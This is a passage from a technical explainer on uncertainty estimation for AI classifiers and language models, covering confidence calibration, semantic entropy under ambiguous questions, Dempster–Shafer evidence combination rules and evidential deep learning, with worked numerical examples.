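A threshold is more misleading when the model's most confident answers are less accurate than its less confident ones. Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, tested whether four multimodal models could tell real photographs from AI-generated ones, using the kind of images people submit in legal disputes, such as pictures of damaged goods. The models could answer "real", "synthetic" or "unsure", and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. All four were less accurate at the top of the scale. GPT-5.1 was right 65% of the time at a confidence of 5 and 29% at 7, while Gemini 3 Pro was right 91% of the time at 6 and 51% at 7. A confidence threshold would have sent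 the more accurate answers for review and accepted the less accurate ones. The models chose "unsure" in only 9 of 5,600 answers.

The models never labelled a real photograph as synthetic, but they labelled many synthetic images as real with high confidence. GPT-5.1 correctly labelled 32% of the synthetic images. Because six in seven images in the dataset were synthetic, only about 20% of its "real" labels were correct. With equal numbers of real and synthetic images, about 60% would have been correct.

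Tan and colleagues combined each verdict and its confidence rating into one scale, from confidently real to confidently synthetic. On this scale, GPT-5.1 ranked a synthetic image above a real one 75% of the time, compared with 69% for lay people. A threshold on this scale could therefore be useful, even though a threshold on stated confidence alone was not.

### Several right answers and missing context

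Scores for free-form answers also have to allow for different wordings of the same answer. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, does this by sampling several answers to a question, grouping those with the same meaning and calculating the entropy across the groups. Two answers have the same meaning if each implies the other. If eight of ten answers say "Paris" in various ways and two say "Lyon", the semantic entropy is 0.72 bits.

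Semantic entropy measures how much the answers vary, whatever the reason. A model asked to name a desert animal might answer "camel" four times, "scorpion" three times and "fennec fox" three times, which gives an entropy of 1.57 bits. The model might also give three different dates for an obscure battle in the same proportions. The entropy would be the same, but at most one of the dates could be right.

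*Why Don't You Know?* measures how much such differences matter, using 539 sets of three related questions. The first question in each set has one right answer. The second accepts any one of several answers, as in "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." The third removes key details from the first, so nobody could answer it without asking for clarification. GPT-5 drafted the questions, and people checked and corrected them.

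The experiment tested 16 scores on five models: Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 14B and GPT-4.1. GPT-5 judged the answers. For the third type of question, it counted an answer as correct only if the model asked for clarification, which the models almost never did.

The prediction rejection ratio (PRR) measures how much accuracy improves as one discards the most uncertain answers first, up to 75% of all answers. It divides the average improvement over random discarding by the improvement from a perfect order, which discards all the wrong answers first. A score that gains 6 percentage points where a perfect order would gain 10 has a PRR of 0.6, and random discarding has a PRR of 0. The table gives the average PRR over the five models for six of the scores.

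| Score | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, mixed with underspecified questions | All three types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the whole answer | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 | 0.415 |
| Entropy of sampled answers | 0.587 | 0.425 | 0.439 | 0.426 |
| Number of different meanings | 0.448 | 0.302 | 0.336 | 0.308 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
| Semantic density (how closely sampled answers cluster around the answer's meaning) | 0.644 | 0.392 | 0.427 | 0.379 |
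| Stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |

All 16 scores did worse in each of the other three settings than on questions with one right answer. PRR fell by 0.13 to 0.35 for questions with several right answers, by 0.11 to 0.22 when the mix included underspecified questions, and by 0.14 to 0.29 for all three types together. Semantic density was the best score for questions with one right answer, but the plain entropy of sampled answers was best for all three types together. The scores were still far better than random, so a threshold on any of them would have removed some errors.

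The two added types of question cause opposite failures. Questions with several right answers inflate the uncertainty score. If a model knows N equally good answers and divides its probability evenly among them, each has a probability of 1/N, and an uncertainty score based on the answer's probability is log N. If the model knows four desert animals, for example, each has a probability of 0.25, the same as if it were guessing among four dates.

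Underspecified questions lower the measured uncertainty. A model that settles on one reading of "When did she resign?" may give the same date every time, with high probability. In the experiment, underspecified questions had lower uncertainty scores than questions the models simply got wrong.

Moving the threshold cannot fix both failures. A stricter threshold catches more of the underspecified questions but sends more valid desert-animal answers for review, and a looser one does the reverse.

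Stronger models might have less trouble. GPT-4.1's stated confidence had a PRR of 0.855 on questions with one right answer, about twice that of Llama 3.1 8B or Gemma 3 12B, and it remained competitive with the other scores on questions with several. The experiment did not include reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

### Why the probabilities cannot settle it

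Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, give a mathematical explanation for part of this. They compare p, the model's probabilities for answers with different meanings, with p\*, the true distribution of answers to the question. The total uncertainty is the cross-entropy between the two, which has two parts:

total uncertainty = H(p\*) + KL(p\*‖p)

KL(p\*‖p) = Σᵢ p\*ᵢ log₂ (p\*ᵢ / pᵢ)

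Tomov and colleagues call the first part, the entropy of the true distribution, aleatoric uncertainty. They call the second part epistemic uncertainty. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones.

If a question has only one right answer, the first part is zero and the second is −log₂ of the probability that the model gives to that answer. High entropy then guarantees high epistemic uncertainty. For example, if no answer has a probability above 0.5, neither does the right one, so the epistemic uncertainty is at least 1 bit. If the model has a low average loss, low entropy usually means low epistemic uncertainty, because such a model can't be confidently wrong very often. Low entropy doesn't guarantee it, though, because the model may still have put nearly all its probability on a wrong answer.

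Both guarantees fail when several answers can be right. Suppose a model gives each of four answers a probability of 0.25. The epistemic uncertainty is zero if the true distribution is also even, but 2 bits if only one answer is right. The model's probabilities are the same in both cases, so no calculation from them alone can distinguish the two.

For any p over K answers, the true distribution may equal p, which makes the epistemic uncertainty zero. Or the only right answer may be the one the model considers least likely. That answer's probability under p is at most 1/K, so the epistemic uncertainty is then at least log₂ K.

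An ensemble of models has the same problem. Researchers often measure disagreement in an ensemble by its mutual information, which is the entropy of the models' average prediction minus the average entropy of their separate predictions. If four models are each certain of a different answer, the mutual information is 2 bits, the maximum for four answers. But the average prediction is exactly right if the four answers are in fact equally likely.

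These results assume that the answers can be sorted into classes and that the model is flexible enough to represent p\*. They concern questions that have several right answers no matter how precisely they are worded, so they do not explain the failures on underspecified questions. They cover both scores calculated from p and the mutual information of ensembles, but for probes, Tomov and colleagues offer only experimental evidence.

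Their experiments needed questions with a known p\*, which is hard to obtain, so they took questions with several answers from two existing datasets and counted how often Wikipedia supports each answer. For the name of a princess in the film *Frozen*, the counts were 188 for Elsa and 91 for Anna, or probabilities of 0.67 and 0.33. The resulting datasets, MAQA\* and AmbigQA\*, have 468 and 2,553 questions. Other large text collections gave similar distributions.

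Tomov and colleagues measured how often each score put two questions in the right order of epistemic uncertainty, where random ordering would give 0.5. Across six models, semantic entropy ranged from 0.73 to 0.91 on TriviaQA, whose questions have single answers, but from 0.52 to 0.59 on MAQA\* and from 0.57 to 0.67 on AmbigQA\*. Mutual information fell from at least 0.85 on TriviaQA to at most 0.51 on MAQA\* and 0.60 on AmbigQA\*. On the most ambiguous questions, several scores tended to give the wrong order.

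The scores may still be useful for review. A model that gives Elsa a probability of 0.99 and Anna 0.01 has an epistemic uncertainty of 1.3 bits by this definition, because its probability for Anna is too low. But its answer is right, so a reviewer would have nothing to correct. This may be one reason *Why Don't You Know?*, which counted right and wrong answers, found weaker performance rather than a complete collapse.

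Epistemic uncertainty in this sense also differs from ignorance, meaning a lack of evidence. Someone who knows nothing about the untossed coin and gives it a 0.5 chance of heads has no epistemic uncertainty if the coin happens to be fair.

### Adding an ambiguity signal

Adding information that the probabilities leave out can repair a score. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, found that entropy-based scores made some models abstain unreliably. They combined entropy with a probe for correctness, which could help when a model repeats the same mistake, since ten identical wrong answers have a semantic entropy of zero. Across three sets of questions and four model families, the combined score was generally better calibrated and gave fewer errors for the same coverage.

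*The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* adds an estimate of whether the question is ambiguous. On clear questions, the error rate rises steeply with semantic entropy, but on ambiguous ones it changes much less. High entropy should therefore count for less if the question is probably ambiguous. One version of the method trains one error predictor for clear questions and another for ambiguous ones, and blends them according to a, the estimated probability of ambiguity:

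error score = (1 − a) × score for clear questions + a × score for ambiguous questions

Suppose the first predictor gives 2, which suggests an error, and the second gives −1, which suggests a right answer. If a is 0.1, the blended score is 1.7 and the answer still looks wrong. If a is 0.75, the score is −0.25 and the answer looks more likely right than wrong. A second version trains a single predictor and shifts its score by a fixed multiple of a. Both versions produce one number, so an organisation can keep using a single threshold.

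For Qwen3-14B, the blended version increased the PRR of semantic entropy from 0.42 to 0.51 on AmbigQA, a set of often ambiguous questions, and from 0.64 to 0.76 on TriviaQA. The gains were much smaller when the predictor already used six uncertainty scores, from 0.555 to 0.571 on AmbigQA and from 0.787 to 0.795 on TriviaQA. The test questions from both datasets had also been used to help choose the settings, so these figures may be somewhat too high.

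It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from recognising ambiguity. The classifier that estimates a was not very good, with an AUROC of 0.73 on AmbigQA and 0.62 on TriviaQA, yet its estimates often helped more than the ambiguity labels. With semantic entropy on TriviaQA, the blended version reached a PRR of 0.76 with the estimates but only 0.67 with the labels. The paper's explanation is that a graded probability is more useful than a yes-or-no label. The labels for TriviaQA came from another language model and may contain mistakes, and the estimates may also carry information about errors that is unrelated to ambiguity.

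A third dataset, NCQA, comes closest to conflict as defined here because its yes-or-no questions have evidence on both sides, such as whether the Middle Ages were the Dark Ages. The blended version increased the PRR of semantic entropy from 0.09 to 0.53, but the second version reduced it to −0.55, far worse than random. With only 234 training questions and 100 test questions, neither figure is reliable. NCQA's grading also accepts both "yes" and "no" for an ambiguous question, so the model can't get it wrong, whereas in *Why Don't You Know?* nearly every answer to an underspecified question counted as an error. An ambiguity signal trained on one kind of question could therefore move the score in the wrong direction on the other.

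Even a perfect confidence score would give only the chance of an error. A model might have a 60% chance of error on both "When did she resign?" and a question about an obscure battle, but it should ask the user who "she" is in the first case and run a search in the second.

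## Belief mass on sets of answers, and what happens when sources disagree

A classifier has to assign all its probability to single answers, even when a caption rules out spam but doesn't indicate whether the post is harassment. Dempster–Shafer theory allows belief to be assigned to the pair "allowed" and "harassment" without dividing it between them.

In *Upper and Lower Probabilities Induced by a Multivalued Mapping*, Dempster (1967) showed how evidence that points to sets of outcomes gives each event an upper and a lower probability, and proposed a rule for combining sources. Shafer turned this into a general theory of belief in his 1976 book, *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence*. In *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence turns 40*, Shafer (2016) recalls that the idea was to distribute belief over a list of hypotheses, assigning some portions to single hypotheses and others only to groups.

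### Mass, belief and plausibility

A mass function m gives every set of candidate answers a number from 0 to 1. The numbers sum to 1, and the empty set gets 0. Mass on a set is belief that the answer is in that set, without favoring any answer within it. Mass on Θ, the set of all candidate answers, is belief that the evidence doesn't assign to any smaller set.

Shafer traces the simplest case to the seventeenth-century bishop George Hooper, who wrote about witnesses of uncertain reliability. If a witness who is reliable with probability 0.8 reports harassment, the report justifies a mass of 0.8 on {harassment}. The other 0.2 goes to Θ rather than to "allowed", because an unreliable witness may still be right by accident.

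Three quantities follow from the masses:

Bel(A) = Σ m(B), over all sets B that lie inside A

Pl(A) = Σ m(B), over all sets B that share at least one answer with A

BetP(x) = Σ m(B) / |B|, over all sets B that contain x

The belief (Bel) in a set of answers A is the total mass on nonempty subsets of A, and its plausibility (Pl) is the total mass on sets that share at least one answer with A. The pignistic probability (BetP) splits each set's mass equally among its members. Suppose a post has a mass of 0.5 on {harassment}, 0.3 on {allowed, harassment} and 0.2 on Θ, the full set {allowed, harassment, spam}. Harassment then has a belief of 0.5 and a plausibility of 1, while "allowed" has a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 0.5. The pignistic probabilities are about 0.72 for harassment, 0.22 for allowed and 0.07 for spam.

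Smets and Kennes (1994), in *The transferable belief model*, keep belief and decision on separate levels. A system stores its evidence as a mass function and converts it to probabilities only when it must decide. The conversion loses the information that distinguishes the two cases below.

| Mass function | Belief and plausibility of "allowed" | Pignistic probabilities (allowed, harassment, spam) |
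|---|---|---|
| 1 on {allowed, harassment} | 0 and 1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 0.5 on {allowed}, 0.5 on {harassment} | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |

The first row shows partial ignorance and the second shows conflict. No score computed from the pignistic probabilities can distinguish them, so a pipeline has to check the masses before converting them to probabilities.

Because the shares are equal, the pignistic probability also depends on how finely the answers are divided, as in the example of the pedestrian and the vehicle. If the platform splits "harassment" into "threats" and "insults", the pignistic probability of "allowed" in the first row falls from one half to one third, but its belief and plausibility stay at 0 and 1.

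### Combining two sources

Dempster's rule combines two mass functions by multiplying each mass from one source by each mass from the other and assigning the product to the answers that the two sets share. If the text and the image of a post each assign 0.8 to harassment and 0.2 to Θ, the combined mass on Θ is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, and the remaining 0.96 goes to harassment. Hooper's rule gives the same result for two witnesses who agree.

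This assumes that the sources are both reliable and independent. The 0.96 would not be justified if the image model had only read the words printed on the picture.

Now suppose the text puts a mass of 0.8 on harassment and the image puts 0.8 on allowed, each with the remaining 0.2 on Θ, as might happen with the party photograph.

| | Image: allowed, 0.8 | Image: Θ, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Text: harassment, 0.8 | nothing in common, 0.64 | harassment, 0.16 |
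| Text: Θ, 0.2 | allowed, 0.16 | Θ, 0.04 |

The conflict mass κ is the sum of all the products that land on sets with no answer in common, here 0.64. The main combination rules differ in what they do with it. If n(A) is the sum of the products that land on A, then:

Dempster's rule: m(A) = n(A) / (1 − κ)

Yager's rule: m(A) = n(A) for every set except Θ, and m(Θ) = n(Θ) + κ

Smets's rule: m(A) = n(A), and m(∅) = κ

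Dempster's rule removes the conflict and scales up the remaining masses to sum to 1. Yager's rule, from *On the Dempster-Shafer framework and new combination rules* (1987), leaves the other masses as they are and moves the conflict to Θ. Smets's rule leaves the conflict on the empty set. The table applies the first two rules to equally strong sources that contradict each other.

| Mass each source gives its own label | κ | Dempster: each label | Dempster: Θ | Yager: each label | Yager: Θ |
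|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.68 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.47 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.82 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.82 | 0.09 | 0.82 |

Under Yager's rule, the last two rows are identical. Two nearly certain sources that contradict each other give the same mass function as two nearly uninformative sources, so no calculation on that function can distinguish the two cases.

Dempster's rule gives different results for those two rows, and the even split between the labels still suggests a conflict. That sign disappears when one source is stronger. If the text gives 0.99 to harassment and the image still gives 0.8 to allowed, κ is 0.79, but Dempster's rule puts 0.95 on harassment and 0.01 on Θ. A pipeline with a threshold of 0.9 would accept the harassment label without any sign that the image supported the other label.

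Dempster's rule discards the conflict, and Yager's relabels it as ignorance. Recording κ next to the combined masses fixes both problems and requires no extra computation, because all of these rules compute κ anyway. Smets's rule records it automatically.

Yager's rule also moves the conflict to the whole list, including answers that neither source supports. In the first row of the table, the pignistic probability of spam rises to 0.23, although the only dispute is between harassment and allowed. A rule by Dubois and Prade avoids this by moving each conflicting product to the union of the two sets, here {allowed, harassment}. Spam then gets only 0.01.

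The other side effect is that the order of the sources matters. Suppose the comments under the post also give 0.8 to harassment. If Yager's rule combines text and image first and then adds the comments, harassment gets 0.70 and Θ gets 0.26. If it combines text and comments first and then adds the image, harassment gets 0.19 and Θ gets 0.78. Once the rule has turned a conflict into ignorance, that conflict no longer counts against a later source. When *InfoGatherer* merges passages about the same question, it avoids this by multiplying all the masses first and moving the conflict to Θ once at the end. In this example, that gives 0.19 to harassment and 0.78 to Θ whatever the order.

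### Zadeh's counterexample

Lotfi Zadeh, the founder of fuzzy logic, objected to the division by 1 − κ with a medical example, which the web page *Zadeh Example* works through. One doctor gives a patient a 0.99 chance of having meningitis and a 0.01 chance of having a brain tumour. A second doctor gives 0.99 to concussion and 0.01 to a tumour. The tumour is the only diagnosis they share, and multiplying their two values for it gives 0.0001, so κ is 0.9999. Dempster's rule divides that 0.0001 by 1 − κ, which is also 0.0001, and makes the tumour certain, although both doctors thought it very unlikely.

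One reply is that nobody should treat the doctors as infallible. Neither left any mass on Θ, so each declared the other's diagnosis impossible. Shafer's method of discounting multiplies a source's masses by its reliability α and moves the remainder to Θ:

mᵅ(A) = α m(A) for every set except Θ

mᵅ(Θ) = 1 − α (1 − m(Θ))

With an α of 0.95 for both doctors, Dempster's rule gives 0.48 to meningitis, 0.48 to concussion, 0.01 to the tumour and 0.03 to Θ. A 5% doubt about each doctor therefore reduces the mass on the tumour from 1 to 0.01.

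Critics think this avoids the problem. *DSmT*, which argues for a rival theory, objects that Zadeh assumed the doctors were fully reliable, and that sources can conflict without being unreliable. *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* also denies that discounting beforehand can solve every such case. The objection is reasonable when the only reason for discounting a source is that it disagrees with the others. Martin (2017), in *Conflict management in information fusion with belief functions*, suggests learning α from a source's past errors where possible, and otherwise estimating it from how much the source conflicts with the rest. A platform with labelled posts can learn α from past errors. Estimating it from conflict would penalise a source for noticing something the others missed.

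Smets (1990) offered a different reply by examining what changes when the right answer may not be on the list. On this reading, κ is evidence for an unlisted answer, so the doctors' disagreement suggests that the patient has some fourth condition. This is often realistic in moderation, where a post that splits the sources between "harassment" and "allowed" might be about self-harm, for which the platform has no label.

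Smets's rule gives 0.9999 to the empty set, which indicates strong conflict, and 0.0001 to the tumour. But the usual conversion to pignistic probabilities divides by 1 − m(∅), which makes the tumour certain again. As Martin points out, the conflict is no longer visible when the decision is made. The mass on the empty set is useful as a warning only if somebody checks it before the conversion.

Haenni argued in 2005 that the fault lies in how Zadeh modelled the case. The first doctor considered only meningitis and a tumour, and the second only concussion and a tumour. *Zadeh Example* builds on this by assuming that at least one of the doctors is right. This puts a combined mass of 0.98 on {meningitis, concussion} and gives the tumour a belief of 0.0001 and a plausibility of 0.02. The result matches most people's intuition and describes the state of knowledge as partial ignorance between two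 diagnoses. However, combining sources with "or" in this way can lower belief even when they agree. Two sources that each put 0.8 on harassment would yield only 0.64.

A last option is to leave the sources uncombined. Zadeh and Ralescu (2013), in *On the Combinability of Evidence in the Dempster-Shafer Theory*, describe a table with a row for each individual and a column for each source, where each entry is a set of possible answers. They allow combination only if the table can be filled in so that the two entries in every row overlap. Suppose there are 100 posts. If the text column has "harassment" in 80 rows and the image column has "allowed" in 80, the two must clash in at least 60 rows, so the sources fail the test. If each has its label in only 10 rows, the labels can go in different rows, and the sources pass. The doctors fail because "meningitis" overlaps with neither of the second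 doctor's diagnoses.

*A Survey on Uncertainty Reasoning and Quantification for Decision Making* (Guo, Wan and colleagues, 2022) cites Dubois and Prade's view that no single rule suits every situation. The replies to Zadeh show why, since each attributes the conflict to a different cause: a faulty source, a missing answer, or a difference in what the sources considered. You can't tell from the masses alone which cause is right.

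### What κ measures

κ does not cleanly measure disagreement between sources, so recording it would not settle the matter. Suppose two sources both give 0.5 to harassment and 0.5 to allowed. They agree completely, yet the products that pair harassment with allowed sum to 0.5, so κ is 0.5. Martin concludes that κ does not measure conflict between mass functions at all. *Contradiction measures and specificity degrees of basic belief assignments* (2011) notes that every function of κ has the same defect, so rescaling it does not help.

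One defence of κ depends on what "no conflict" means. *Complementary Lipschitz continuity results for the distribution of intersections or unions* (2018) reports that Destercke and Burger showed κ meets their requirements for a measure of conflict if two sources count as free of conflict only when every set that one supports overlaps with every set that the other supports. Two even splits between harassment and allowed do not meet that condition. κ is in effect the chance that independent draws from the two sources contradict each other, and it mixes the conflict within each source with the conflict between them. This mixing is not always a drawback for review, because an even split within one source is also conflict in the wider sense used for classifiers.

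Other measures isolate the disagreement between sources. One is a distance between mass functions that accounts for overlap between sets. Martin multiplies this distance by one minus a degree of inclusion, the share of pairs of sets in which one source's set lies inside the other's. The table compares the three measures, and any mass not listed is on Θ.

| First source | Second source | κ | Distance | Martin's measure |
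|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 harassment | 0.8 allowed | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 0.1 harassment | 0.1 allowed | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 harassment, 0.5 allowed | the same | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 harassment | all mass on Θ | 0 | 0.65 | 0 |

The distance is zero for identical sources, but in the last row it counts a lack of information as disagreement. A router using it would report a conflict whenever a post had harassing text and a blank image. Martin's measure gets all four rows right. A looser version counts a set as included if it lies inside at least one of the other source's sets. That version would be useless here because it gives zero whenever both sources leave any mass on Θ.

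κ also grows with the number of sources. If ten sources each give 0.8 to harassment, 0.1 to allowed and 0.1 to Θ, they all favour the same label, but the mass on the empty set after combining all ten is 0.65. That is about the same as for the text and the image that flatly contradicted each other. Averaging κ over pairs of sources removes this effect, giving 0.16 for the ten sources and 0.64 for the text and image.

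### The number of sets

A list of n answers has 2ⁿ subsets. Three labels have 8, ten labels have 1,024, and the 72 codes for teachers' messages have about 4.7 × 10²¹. No model can learn or store a mass for each of that many subsets, so practical systems allow mass only on certain sets.

The most common restriction permits only single answers and Θ, which makes 73 sets for the 72 codes. *InfoGatherer* also permits pairs, which would make 2,629. Using only single answers and Θ keeps the calculations fast but can't represent partial ignorance. If the evidence shows that a post is either harassment or allowed, the system must split its mass between those two labels, which looks like conflict, or put it on Θ, which loses the information that the post isn't spam. The gap between belief and plausibility is also the same for every answer, because it equals the mass on Θ.

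### A network that combines masses

Sulc (2026), in *Neural Networks with Differentiable Belief-Function Layers*, built Yager's rule into an image classifier with this restriction. One network turns the image into a list of features, and three small output layers, called heads, each turn those features into a mass function. A head gives label i an amount of evidence eᵢ, and its masses are:

m(label i) = eᵢ / (E + W)

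m(Θ) = W / (E + W)

Here E is the total evidence and W is a constant, set to the number of labels. With ten labels and 90 units of evidence, a head leaves 10/(90 + 10), or 0.1, on Θ. Yager's rule then combines the heads one after another. Training rewards mass on the correct label and slightly penalizes mass on Θ.

Sulc chose Yager's rule mainly because it keeps gradients small during training. Gradients measure how much a small change in one quantity affects another, and a network learns by following them. Dempster's rule divides by 1 − κ, which makes the gradients larger as the heads disagree more. In Sulc's example, the largest gradient grows from 1.33 at a κ of 0.25 to about 5,000 at a κ of 0.9998, whereas under Yager's rule no gradient is ever above 1. Networks trained with Dempster's rule therefore need an artificial limit on the division.

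The order of the heads made almost no difference on the CIFAR-10 test set, although order mattered a lot for the three sources above. No image changed its label when the order changed, mainly because the heads rarely disagreed (mean κ was only 0.022).

Sulc tested whether the mass on Θ rises on inputs that people find hard. CIFAR-10H has votes from about 50 annotators on each of 10,000 small photographs, and the network never saw those votes. The mass on Θ had a Spearman correlation of 0.278 with the annotators' disagreement (1 would mean identical rankings). For a network trained with Dempster's rule, the correlation was 0.263, a difference within the margin of error. On ChaosNLI, where 100 people judge how two sentences relate to each other, the correlation was 0.346 for the mass on Θ under Yager's rule, lower than the 0.390 for the entropy of softmax probabilities. Each figure comes from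 a single training run.

A queue sorted by Yager's Θ would therefore look much like one sorted by Dempster's Θ, and on text, plain entropy would do slightly better. Yager's rule did produce larger values, with Θ averaging 0.044 on the most contested tenth of the photographs, compared with 0.005 under Dempster's rule. Sulc argues that this allows the mass to be read as an amount of ignorance without recalibration. But 0.044 is very small for photographs that people disagree about, and a platform would have to look at real cases to find a useful threshold.

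It is also doubtful whether the amount is ignorance. Sulc explains that it rises because an ambiguous image makes the heads disagree more, which increases κ, and the rule adds κ to Θ. If the two networks behave alike apart from the rule, the gap between 0.044 and 0.005 implies that nearly nine tenths of the "ignorance" on the most contested photographs is conflict between heads. We cannot tell from the annotators' votes alone what kind of uncertainty the amount reflects, because they do not show why people disagree.

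Treating disagreement as ignorance is more defensible for this network than it would be for a text and an image, because the three heads read the same features and learned from the same data. In that respect they are like the ten networks that split over a post. The heads' lack of independence also showed up in another test, in which Sulc had the network learn a reliability for every head except the first and then fed one head corrupted features. That head's reliability was the lowest but still at least 0.9999, so discounting by reliability had practically no effect.

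A cleaner test of ignorance is whether Θ rises on images unlike anything in the training data. Sulc tried seven collections of such images, including house numbers and pure noise. Over five training runs, Yager's Θ separated them from ordinary test images with an average AUROC of 0.86, and Dempster's with 0.91. An ensemble of five ordinary networks reached 0.95. Dempster's Θ, which leaves out κ, was somewhat better than Yager's at detecting unfamiliar inputs, although Yager's results varied enough between runs to make the gap uncertain. Reporting κ and the product of the heads' uncommitted masses as two numbers would avoid having to choose between the two versions of Θ, and Sulc notes that Yager's rule makes both numbers available.

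### Moving part of the conflict

Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha (2026), in *EVIDENTIALRAG*, apply the same ideas to a language model that answers questions from passages found by a search. A smaller language model reads five passages and scores how strongly each one supports each candidate answer. The system turns the scores into masses on single answers and Θ, so an irrelevant passage puts nearly everything on Θ. It then combines the passages with a rule that moves only a share λ of the conflict:

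m(Θ) = h + λκ

Here h is the product of the two uncommitted masses, and the rest goes to the single answers in proportion to their support. Setting λ to 1 gives Yager's rule. The default λ is 0.6, so if two sources each put a mass of 0.8 on a different answer, the mass on Θ is 0.04 + 0.6 × 0.64 = 0.42. Dempster's rule would give 0.11 and Yager's 0.68.

The main model's response depends on the final mass on Θ. The model answers directly if the mass is below 0.35, explains that the sources disagree if it is from 0.35 up to 0.65, and declines to answer if it is 0.65 or higher. Hossain and colleagues compared several settings on questions whose retrieved passages were unreliable or contradictory.

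| Rule | Responses with an unsupported or contradicted claim | Conflicts that the response acknowledged and handled with caution |
|---|---|---|
| Dempster's | 45.6% | 31.2% |
| λ = 0 | 42.1% | 38.4% |
| λ = 0.3 | 37.5% | 46.2% |
| λ = 0.6 | 34.8% | 51.2% |
| λ = 1 (Yager's) | 35.2% | 49.8% |

Letting the conflict raise the uncertainty score clearly works better than discarding it, but the difference between 0.6 and 1 is within the noise. Part of the gain comes from declining or hedging more often, which the system did on 39% of these questions, compared with 25% for the strongest rival. But a combined measure of factual accuracy also rose, from 38.5 to 47.1. Raising the two thresholds to 0.50 and 0.80 reduced refusals to 28%, as expected, but it also reduced the share of responses with unsupported claims to 32%, which is hard to explain.

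A moderate mass on Θ does not always mean disagreement, though the middle route assumes it does. Two contradictory passages with masses of 0.9 leave 0.496 on Θ. Two contradictory passages with masses of only 0.35 leave the same amount, but there the main problem is a lack of evidence. Two passages that weakly support the same answer, with masses of 0.3, leave 0.49. In all three cases the system would tell the model to explain a disagreement, though in the last there is none. The average κ between pairs of passages would distinguish the three cases, at 0.81, 0.12 and 0, but the system uses it only as a diagnostic.

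## Evidence counts learned by a classifier

Each head of Sulc's network turns an image into amounts of evidence before the network combines them. This step comes from evidential deep learning, which *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty* (Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir, 2018) proposed as a replacement for softmax. The network learns an evidence count for each class, and two formulas turn the counts into a measure of ignorance and a measure of conflict. The formulas work as intended, and most of the dispute is about the counts.

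### From counts to probabilities

An evidential network ends in a function such as ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero and leaves the others unchanged. The output for class k is an amount of evidence eₖ, which can be any number from zero upwards. It is roughly a weighted number of training examples that support the class. The next step adds one to each amount:

αₖ = eₖ + 1

S = α₁ + α₂ + … + α_K

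Here K is the number of classes. The α values are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over the class probabilities themselves. Its density at any set of probabilities is proportional to:

p₁^(α₁ − 1) × p₂^(α₂ − 1) × … × p_K^(α_K − 1)

Without evidence, every exponent is zero, so the density is flat and all sets of class probabilities are equally plausible. Evidence creates a peak, which narrows as S grows. The mean probability of class k is αₖ/S. With two classes this formula is Laplace's rule, which gives a mean probability of heads of 501/1,002 for the coin with 500 heads in 1,000 tosses and 1/2 for the new coin. Both means are 0.5, but the standard deviation of that probability is 0.016 for the tested coin and 0.29 for the new one.

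The counts also give the masses that Sulc's heads use, eₖ/S on each class k and K/S on Θ. The mass on Θ is the vacuity, the share of the parameter total S that comes from the 1 added to each class's count. In an example from Sensoy and colleagues, a network with ten classes assigns a belief of 0.8 to one class and 0 to the others. The vacuity is 0.2, so S is 10/0.2 = 50 and the evidence for that class is 0.8 × 50 = 40.

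Vacuity depends on the number of classes as well as on the evidence. With 98 units of evidence, it is 0.02 for two classes but 0.42 for the 72 codes for teachers' messages, so a cut-off chosen for one set of classes won't suit a set of a different size.

The training data contain labels but no correct values for the evidence. The loss is therefore the average squared error of class probabilities drawn from the Dirichlet distribution:

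loss = Σₖ [(yₖ − p̂ₖ)² + p̂ₖ(1 − p̂ₖ) / (S + 1)]

Here yₖ is 1 for the observed label and 0 for the others, and p̂ₖ is the mean probability. The first term shrinks as the mean approaches the label. The second is the variance, which shrinks as the evidence grows. Sensoy and colleagues add a penalty for misleading evidence. To compute it, they reset the observed class's parameter to 1 and measure the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the resulting distribution and the flat distribution.

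Suppose a two-class network gives the parameters (50, 50) to a post labeled "allowed". The loss is 0.505, and the penalty for the 49 units of evidence for the other class is 2.93. With no evidence for either class, the loss would be 0.667 and the penalty zero. The penalty is meant to shrink the total evidence to zero when the network cannot classify an input correctly. Its weight rises to 1 over the first ten passes through the training data.

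Sensoy and colleagues gradually rotated a handwritten 1. Between 60 and 100 degrees, an ordinary network classified it as a 2 with high probability. The evidential network's class probabilities fell sharply after about 50 degrees, and its uncertainty rose.

### Vacuity and dissonance in three cases

Vacuity is the same whether the evidence all supports one class or is evenly split, so subjective logic, the branch of belief theory behind these formulas, has a separate measure of conflict called dissonance. It starts from the balance between two beliefs, where bₖ is the mass on class k:

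Bal(bᵢ, bⱼ) = 1 − |bᵢ − bⱼ| / (bᵢ + bⱼ)

The balance is 1 if the beliefs are equal and 0 if either is zero. Dissonance then combines all the pairs:

Diss = Σᵢ bᵢ × [Σⱼ bⱼ Bal(bᵢ, bⱼ)] / [Σⱼ bⱼ], where j runs over every class except i

For each class, the formula averages the balance between that class and each rival, giving more weight to rivals with more belief, and multiplies the average by the belief in the class. With two classes, the results add up to twice the smaller belief.

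Hu and Khan (2021), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reliable Text Classification*, illustrate the measures with a classifier that sorts restaurant reviews into positive and negative.

| Text | Parameters (positive, negative) | Mean probabilities | Vacuity | Dissonance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A review that calls the restaurant the worst ever | (1, 99) | 0.01, 0.99 | 2/100 = 0.02 | 0 |
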